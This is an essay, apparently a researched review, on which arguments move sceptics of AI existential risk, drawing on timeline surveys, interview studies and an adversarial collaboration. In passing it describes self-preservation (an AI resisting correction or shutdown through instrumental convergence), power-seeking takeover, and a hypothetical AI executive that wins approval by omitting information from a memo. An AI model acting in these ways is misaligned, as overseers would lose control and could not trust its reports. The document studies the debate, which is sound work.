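# Which arguments persuade sceptics of AI risk: timelines and other considerations

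## What sceptics are asked to accept, and what counts as persuading them

Some AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, labelled this group "concerned". Sceptics, many of whom are just as familiar with the technology, think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or does not deserve priority now. Concerned people want to persuade sceptics but disagree about how. Many of them think sceptics change their minds once they believe advanced AI is near.

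Two people can both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within ten years and still differ a hundredfold on the chance that it ends in disaster. There is a wide gap of this kind between many AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Individual estimates differ even more. A person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is informally called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives figures ranging from zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field) to almost 100% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville).

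Those numbers do not all measure the same thing. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many experts give no time frame, and "doom" may mean extinction or only a permanent loss of control. "Existential catastrophe" usually means human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2024) and finds that the term's meaning is not completely clear. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues narrow it to extinction because the public debate is mostly about that.

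### The case in six premises

Written out in full, the case for worrying now asks a sceptic to accept six things:

1. Someone will build advanced AI: AGI, and perhaps superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in all relevant domains.
2. It will come soon enough to matter now.
3. It will transform the world quickly.
4. It may have goals its makers did not intend.
5. It could overpower people.
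6. Society will not respond adequately.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another named level of AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI's abilities and effects grow after AGI exists. The classic argument for a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at doing so with each improvement.

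The premise about goals rests on two claims, which Swoboda and colleagues lay out. The first is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend is called the alignment problem. The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with nearly any goal. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would then have a reason to resist correction. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the rest of the argument, which is that such systems might seek power, that they might get it, and that the result could be a catastrophe.

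*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) presents a shorter version of the case, with only two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity could ban the research. Failing that, the systems' own goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. None of this depends on a date, and Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the argument covers the next few thousand years. The claim that AI will destroy humanity soon is therefore not needed to argue that it will do so eventually, but it is part of the argument that anyone alive today should drop something else to attend to the risk.

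The hundredfold gap can arise even between people who agree about timelines. Suppose two people both put the chance of AGI within ten years at 90%, which covers the first two premises. One gives each of the remaining four premises a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, and reaches an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or about 37%. The other gives each of the four 25% and reaches 0.9 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.35%. A roughly threefold difference on each of the four premises produces a 105-fold difference in the result.

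Sceptics sometimes turn the multiplication of probabilities into an objection. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, has complained that doomsday scenarios need a long run of if-then steps, any one of which could fail. There are two decent replies. The first is that the steps are not independent, since an AI that can outwit people also makes an adequate response less likely. The second is that there is more than one route to extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists five, according to whether the intent to kill lies with states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. A sceptic who rejects the "unintended goals" step has ruled out only some of these. The second reply does change the subject somewhat, though, because a terrorist with an obedient AI is a different worry from a disobedient AI.

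### Where sceptics leave the argument

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) provides the standard list of objections, sorted into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) condenses these to priority, technical and other, which is easier to work with. A longer catalogue, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), arranges the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". This assumes that the objections are mistaken, and one of the catalogue's two compilers is among the most pessimistic people in the field. The catalogue is useful for learning what sceptics argue, but it is little help in judging whether they are right.

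Sceptics speak more for themselves in the 22 interviews that make up Trötzmüller (2022), *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*. EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and they take unusual risks more seriously than most people do. Half of the interviewees had spent between ten and fifty hours in total on AI safety, and just over half did not work with AI. Trötzmüller recruited them through online groups and did not count how often each argument came up, so the interviews show the range of objections but not how common each one is. They also predate ChatGPT, and some answers now look dated. One interviewee, for example, doubted that a computer could ever deal with a complex or nuanced question.

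Objections to prioritising AI risk are often about timing. One interviewee thought safety research made good sense if AGI was 50 or 60 years away, but did not expect AGI even by then, and so wanted the money to go first to reducing the risks of nuclear war and bioweapons. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, answers this sort of objection by arguing that progress is faster than sceptics believe, and that safety research needs the time even if AGI is distant. The second argument makes the date matter less, so it can persuade someone whose timeline has not changed.

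Other priority objections are compatible with all six premises. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worry that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI already does. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% could still agree. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Distraction Argument" and find its causal claims weak. For instance, they see no evidence that talk of extinction drove the surge of investment in AI, and they find the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. In practice, people seldom raise this objection on its own. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom they quote, calls the danger very unlikely and says that it draws attention from more important things.

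Technical sceptics dispute what the machines will be like. Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees did not accept the first premise. One version of their argument is that today's systems capture statistical relationships, general intelligence needs something else that nobody has identified, and success at capturing those relationships is no evidence of progress towards general intelligence. LeCun rejects the premise about goals. He argues that people want resources and influence because evolution gave them those drives, and that engineers have no reason to build them into a machine. Yampolskiy answers that instrumental convergence would produce such drives without anyone installing them. The two disagree about a mechanism, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive would not settle their dispute. The same disagreement divides those who see AI as a tool from those who see it as an agent.

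Critch and Tsimerman say they constantly encounter the question "But how?" in policy debates. One interviewee granted that an AI might be very clever, and might even want to destroy humanity, but still thought world domination "a legitimately hard thing to do". It takes money and time, they argued, and organisations with far greater resources would resist as soon as they suspected the plan. To be persuaded, this person needs an explanation of the steps and means the AI would use, rather than more evidence that it will be clever.

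The "other" category covers several objections. Some people reject the last premise and trust regulation to prevent the worst. A few accept all six premises but would welcome more advanced successors to humanity. Others distrust the people making the case. One interviewee said the AI safety community looked like a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did much to start it. Another asked how far to trust researchers who say their own problem is the most important one. Arguments about AI do not address this distrust, but a different speaker might overcome it.

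The published labels do not match the premises exactly. Yampolskiy files "no obvious path to AGI" and "a slow takeoff will give us time" under priorities, yet both are factual claims about how the technology will develop. The label "priority sceptic" can therefore cover both someone who doubts the forecast and someone who believes it but cares more about another problem, such as malaria. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, sorts people by which step of the argument they reject. It calls those who think AI will stall "Fizzlers", those who doubt it could win "How-skeptics", and those who doubt it would want to "Why-skeptics".

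### Four things "persuaded" can mean

Trötzmüller screened people by asking whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, and whether effective altruists overrate AI safety as a cause. Trötzmüller included anyone who answered "no" to the first question or "yes" to the second. Many of them accepted the danger, and quite a few of these were worried about alignment but did not want it to have more resources. Trötzmüller had planned to report separate totals for the two questions but gave up because people discussing whether the cause was overrated kept returning to how likely the catastrophe was.

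At least four changes can count as persuasion. A sceptic may come to think catastrophe is more likely. They may give the problem higher priority relative to other uses of money and attention. They may support a policy, such as mandatory testing or a halt to development. Or they may act, for example by changing jobs, donating or writing to a legislator.

The priority a risk deserves depends on how much can be done about it as well as how likely it is. Roughly, the value of extra effort is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. That value is zero for someone who puts the risk at 30% and thinks nothing can be done. Someone who puts it at 1% but thinks research could halve it would expect that research to raise the chance of human survival by half a percentage point, which is a great deal. One interviewee listed what they would have to believe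 before taking the threat seriously: that there is a point of no return, that nobody can detect it in advance, that it still lies ahead, that action today makes reaching it less likely, and that people can work out which actions those are. Someone could reject the last two, which concern remedies, and still expect a catastrophe.

Supporting a policy also depends on beliefs about whether it would work and what its drawbacks would be. One interviewee thought rogue researchers would evade any controls. Another asked why nobody was discussing a total ban if the danger was so great, and seems to have taken the silence as a sign that the people who were worried did not quite mean it. In 2023 Hinton and many others signed the best-known public statement on the subject, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear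 war. It gives no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

Getting sceptics to act is the hardest part. Yampolskiy describes people who accept the science but never act on it. Some have a respectable reason. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees, for example, admired the people already working on AI safety so much that more help seemed unnecessary.

A single argument can even move these outcomes in opposite directions. For example, a listener who comes to believe that nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle, should raise their p(doom), but may also conclude that research on control is a waste of money and that only a ban makes sense. Yampolskiy calls someone who accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is possible an "AI safety skeptic". Whether a campaigner who persuaded someone to take this view has succeeded depends on the campaigner's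 goal.

### The crux and the argument that works

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue, so finding the crux between two camps seems the obvious way to learn what would persuade either of them.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such points in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, using language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were settled. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements are over whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether countermeasures will emerge, as they have for past technologies, when there is no second chance. Four other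 disagreements between them follow from the one about gradual arrival. Across the podcast's debate on existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up about 40% of root disagreements and forecasts about 26%, against 11% for values. Podcast guests who talk about AI are a technical group, and the general public might divide differently.

Identifying a crux correctly may not change anyone's mind. Both sides can only guess whether failures will be recoverable until there has been a serious one. Koçak and colleagues also say that the reasons people state need not match their private reasons for holding an opinion, so a sceptic who loses the argument about off switches may remain a sceptic.

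An argument about timelines can also persuade two people even when timelines are not the crux between them. Suppose the two forecasters had both started out giving AGI within ten years a 30% chance, and new evidence raised both to 90%. Each one's estimate of catastrophe in that period would triple, the sceptic's from about 0.12% to 0.35% and the other's from about 12% to 37%, but the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 105.

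For some people, the expected date of AGI is decisive. When Trötzmüller asked about AGI arriving in 20 years, one interviewee dropped an objection to spending on AI safety and said that anyone actually convinced of that date should invest a lot of effort, even with poor odds of success. The interviewee who trusted powerful organisations to notice and resist a hostile AI had given no date.

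## Whether advanced AI will arrive, and when

If advanced AI is far off, that is a reason not to worry about it this year, but it doesn't make the technology safe. Suppose two people both believe that AGI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe once it exists, but one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2125. They agree on how much danger humanity will face, but disagree about who will face it and how long people have to prepare. The second person can reasonably leave the preparation to a later generation, which will know what the technology looks like.

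Even if AGI is distant, whether it makes sense to wait depends on how long preparation takes. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can start in 2045 if safety research takes 15 years, but should have started in 2000 if it takes 60. A forecast also covers a range of dates, so someone whose best guess is 2060 may still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2035 and has to decide what to do about that possibility.

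Expecting advanced AI soon could make people worry more for two reasons. The danger would fall within a period they care about, such as their own working life. They might also expect AI to be more dangerous because researchers and governments will have had less time to prepare.

### The argument from a 1% chance

Because dates are hard to agree on, some people concerned about AI risk try to make their case with almost no forecast. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out an "ultra-minimal argument". It argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. It adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive superintelligence, and that people could gradually lose control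 of their future even without sudden jumps in AI's abilities. On this view, a 1% chance within a decade is enough to create a credible near-term risk of extinction, which people should not neglect. The philosopher concludes that AI risk deserves urgent investigation and precautions.

A listener can accept all of this while giving superintelligence only a 1% chance of appearing in the next five years, because the argument depends mostly on the size of the stakes. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone once it arrived, the combined chance would be one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths.

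Several readers disputed the 1% figure. One commenter argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, and that recent progress should not raise it because language models cannot identify the abilities they lack and then learn them. The commenter recalled the 1840s, when the engineer Luigi Menabrea had high hopes for Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer and the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers. The first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. The philosopher replied that Lovelace and Menabrea should still have thought rapid progress more likely in their own decade than in an ordinary one, even if they were 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. Another reader started from a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Cutting that to a fifth for the coming decade still leaves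 0.5%.

A different critic complained that nothing could refute such numbers. If ten years pass without AGI, the person who said 2% and the person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right. The critic added that the same reasoning would oblige everyone to take Hinduism seriously, since it has far more believers, including more professors, and the stakes are also very large.

A sceptic can fairly object to a made-up probability of advanced AI arriving soon, but 1% is low by the standards of people who work on the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 that asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, provided that no major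 disruption held science back. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers have no special skill at forecasting, but a sceptic who puts the chance below 1% needs to explain why that forecast is more than ten times too high.

The commenter who brought up Lovelace went on to make a better objection, which is that even granting the 1%, AI safety would be a poor use of effort, because companies, universities and governments already take it seriously and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. Forecasts cannot resolve this objection. One possible reply is that the philosopher mostly recommends investigation, which is how people find out whether anything useful can be done. That is a good enough reply to someone who thinks the subject is not worth discussing, which is the view the post argues against, but it would not persuade a donor to move money from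 malaria to AI.

### Ninety-seven interviews in early 2022

Some sceptics reject even the 1%, because they think AGI will never come. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, and many of them held this view. Gates picked 92 of the 97 from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. The largest group was the 38 PhD students. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains 11 conversations, whose interviewees received a cold email and were paid to talk for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom.

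Gates's question about AGI was not neutral. Gates first gave a short speech about the ten years since the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, ending with GPT-3, a language model that could write text, translate and do some coding and mathematics. Gates then asked the researcher to imagine that the field kept attracting large amounts of money and talent and that hardware kept improving, and asked whether AI able to replace all current human jobs would ever exist, and if so when.

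Two arguments about risk followed: the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, in particular the incentive to stop people from shutting the system off. To illustrate the second, Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and gets it by leaving information out of a one-page memo.

Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AGI would come, and 22% thought it never would, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. The 73 who expected AGI mostly thought it was remote: 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200, and 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) The researchers answered when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, so these figures are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

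Some of the people who denied that AGI would happen were less firm than they sounded. Of the thirty who said so at some point, nine also gave a date. Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, so those four seem to have changed their minds while talking. Any change among the nine may have been small and may not have made AGI feel more urgent, since only two named a date within 50 years and four said it would take more than 200.

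In the interviews, researchers who accepted either of the two risk arguments were quite likely to expect AGI. Those who expected AGI were also more likely to accept the arguments, but by a smaller margin. Most researchers who rejected at least one argument still thought AGI would come.

Part of this asymmetry would appear even if the two opinions were unrelated. If 75 of 100 researchers expected AGI and 60 accepted a risk argument, which is close to the proportions in the interviews, 45 would then hold both opinions. That would be 75% of those who accepted the argument, but only 60% of those who expected AGI. The better evidence for a real connection is that people who said AGI would never arrive were less likely than the others to accept the arguments. This makes sense, since they have little reason to think about the motives of a machine they don't expect to exist.

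Among people who expected AGI, how soon they expected it had no clear effect on whether they accepted the risk arguments. Those who expected it within 50 years and those who expected it in more than 200 years were both more likely to accept the first argument than those in between, but the group in between agreed most with the second. Researchers who gave a definite period, near or far, were more inclined to accept both arguments than those who gave a very wide range. Most of the groups had only about 20 people, and one person coded most of the answers without a systematic second check, so the details may be noise. Still, a strong link between expecting AGI soon and worrying about it should have shown up more clearly.

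Five to six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a large effect for a single conversation with a stranger, but the researchers were reporting on themselves, to an interviewer they had liked enough that 95% answered the follow-up. There was no comparison group, and everyone heard about timelines and risk together, so it is not possible to tell which part of the conversation made the difference. Gates thought the relationship between the two people mattered a good deal, separately from the arguments, and warned younger campaigners that established researchers have worked-out worldviews and need a real dialogue before they change them.

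### When the forecasts moved

If expecting advanced AI soon makes people worry, researchers should become more worried when forecasts across their field suddenly move earlier. Something close to this happened between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, repeatedly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received replies from 738 researchers in the summer of that year. Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 in October 2023. In the fourteen months between the surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two public letters warned about the dangers of AI.

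Both surveys asked when high-level machine intelligence would be possible. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance 13 years earlier in the second survey than in the first, but estimates of the danger hardly changed.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability that its long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
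| Median probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of the same from failure to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Medians can miss changes, particularly when people answer in round numbers, but the means don't support the idea any better. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. On the two questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment, one mean rose by half a percentage point and the other fell by about one.

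The last row of the table may be the most informative. Between 2016 and 2022, support for more safety research rose by 20 percentage points although the expected date did not change. When the expected date then became much earlier, support stayed the same. A nearer date is therefore very unlikely to be what persuaded many researchers that safety deserved more attention.

This comparison is limited because AI Impacts surveyed separate samples in the two years, so it can't show whether the individuals who came to expect advanced AI sooner also became more worried. Some may have, while less worried newcomers to the field lowered the average. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, although Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, where they checked. Much else also changed in those fourteen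 months. For example, using ChatGPT every day might have reassured some researchers about the technology while also convincing them that more advances were coming.

The wording matters even more, because AI Impacts told people to assume, when answering the question about extremely bad outcomes, that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and set no deadline. A researcher who moves their forecast from 2060 to 2047, but still expects the same things to happen next, should give the same answer as before. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about the first of the two routes from dates to worry, in which danger moves into a period people care about. They test the second, in which a shorter wait makes the arrival itself more dangerous. On average, researchers did not seem to think that it did, and their views on how quickly progress would accelerate afterwards were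 just as steady.

Some researchers object to these questions altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out that not every AI researcher accepts that such machines will ever exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions covered human extinction without giving any mechanism for it. A forecast of earlier arrival would not have answered his objection.

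Critics also suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to fill in the survey. In *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the method, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk. Grace also notes that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

Survey estimates of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues got a 50% date of 2047 when they asked when all tasks would be fully automatable, but 2116 when they asked about all occupations, which is nearly the same question. Researchers who named a year for each of several probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey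 forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that combining thousands of such answers into one curve takes several judgement calls. Since rephrasing a question can double the estimated wait, many researchers probably do not have a settled timeline that an argument could change.

Comparisons between groups of researchers are also inconclusive. In the 2023 survey, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others and gave higher median estimates for extinction, as the timelines view predicts. But *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a breakdown of the 2022 answers, found that researchers in industry expected the technology somewhat sooner than academics did and were less concerned about existential risk in general, though more concerned about failing to control AI. It found a more consistent pattern in how seriously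 researchers took the risk, which increased with how much they had thought about human-level AI. Thinking about the subject may have raised their concern, but people who are already worried about something also tend to think about it more.

Grace ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 was still describing its results as "coming soon".

### Giving people a date

An experiment can vary the forecast date while holding everything else constant, which repeated surveys cannot do. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one that Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers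 to nurses. Each of these groups was given a different year for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast.

Menon and Zhang then asked everyone when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also asked about policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

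Taken together, the three texts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. The date made little difference, and none of the policies gained support. Only the text with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more believable than a forecast of imminent upheaval. UC Merced also reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", which seems inconsistent with that result. But according to the journal article's abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines did not in general increase concern about job loss.

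The 2060 group differed significantly from the group that read no forecast, but that does not mean it differed significantly from the 2026 group, so this result does not show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. A 40-year-old participant would be 76 in 2060 and probably retired, so if people were weighing the threat to their own careers, that forecast should have worried them least. It seems more likely that reading about automation causes a little worry whatever the date, and that an implausibly early date may cancel some of it.

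For the argument about AI risk, the experiment's main weakness is that reading a date barely changed participants' minds about when automation would come. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who really believed a near date would come to support spending on AI safety, as one of Trötzmüller's interviewees did when asked about AGI in 20 years. It does suggest that putting a year in a leaflet will not convince people. Gates, by contrast, had most of an hour with each person and could respond to what they said.

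Menon and Zhang also measured worry about jobs, not about catastrophe, and the two could easily respond differently to a new date. People know what unemployment is like and have some idea of how secure their own work is, whereas few have a settled opinion about human extinction, so a new date may change their views on it more easily. On the other hand, job loss is the more familiar and personal threat, and if a near date cannot make people anxious about that, it may also fail to make them anxious about something more abstract. Menon and Zhang place their result within a larger body of research in which making a risk feel closer often fails to increase support for policies against it.

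### What people expect now

Fewer people now need convincing that AGI is possible. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

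If AGI arrives this century, the median expert forecast for its arrival is 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not arrive this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Both "probably not for decades" and "a one-in-five chance within thirteen years" would be fair descriptions of these figures.

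These forecasts may already be too slow. The panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

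The public's forecasts depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with that reliability in 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. Yet *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a study of US public opinion, reported a median forecast that AGI was only two years away, a period that has now passed. In the same study, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Many Americans therefore expected AGI very soon and were uneasy about it, but these results do not establish that the expectation caused the unease.

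Some groups both expect advanced AI soon and fear it. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined predictions about AI progress in 2025 from a self-selected set of forecasters. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI notes that such opinions are fairly common within the AI safety community, which makes it hard to say which belief came first. Someone may join that community because they think AGI is near and then learn to fear it, or join because they already fear it and then adopt their colleagues' timelines.

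People can expect AGI and still be optimistic about AI. In a worldwide survey of AI researchers covered by Tech Brew (2025), 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The researchers' most common worries were misinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has an advantage over the AI Impacts surveys because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The share of experts who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. This comparison did not measure whether they had become more afraid. Across the full panel in spring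 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public, who expected slower progress.

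## Why people who agree that it will arrive still disagree about the risk

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed about AI risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1% among the eleven sceptics and 25% among the eleven who were concerned. Both groups thought powerful AI would very probably exist by then, so the project is a good way to study why people who agree on that still disagree about the risk.

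The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a question try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, an article about the project followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

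### Who took part

The sceptics came from an earlier tournament run by the institute, where each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates, and the organisers then searched more widely.

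The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover of the world that left most people alive and working would not have met this definition.

Before the discussions, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series about AI, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's position. Between calls, participants argued in an online forum. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

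The 22 participants were hand-picked, so they don't represent sceptics or AI experts in general. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, which partly explains the gap between the groups. Open Philanthropy also helped choose the concerned group, which is another reason not to treat that group's 25% as an expert consensus. The median AI expert in the earlier tournament had given extinction a 3% chance. But Open Philanthropy's involvement probably made this a better test of persuasion, because its staff recommended people they expected to argue the case clearly. The sceptics then put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group.

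### What eight weeks changed

By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether the sceptics' estimates rose or fell overall depends on the choice of average.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to outside events rather than to the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. A fifth had found that *Homo sapiens* was less to blame than they had thought for the extinction of other human species. The sixth gave no reason.

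Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Some of their reasons had little to do with the case for AI risk. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another, who had started at 0.000001%, guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They saw that this made their current forecast too low, since a forecast should already allow for changes the forecaster expects. They multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again, with what they called "very little in the way of logic".

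Such small numbers are hard to interpret. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, unlike uncertainty about a fair die, and that a single probability may express it poorly. If one face of a die has a star and three others might have one, the evidence supports only a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. A sceptic who says 0.12% may be confident that the risk is that low, or may only mean that they have seen no good evidence for a higher figure. New evidence should change the estimate much more in the second case.

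Adversarial collaborations often change participants' beliefs only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with a rival said beliefs had shifted, 24% said beliefs had not shifted, and 41% said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two groups had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. At the end of the project, everyone listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants could explain, for example, that sceptics thought killing every last person would be very hard. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one important exception. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics'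 list of the concerned group's arguments left this out. Misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, but the sceptics may have missed an assumption on which much of the concerned group's case depends.

### Agreement about arrival

The organisers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

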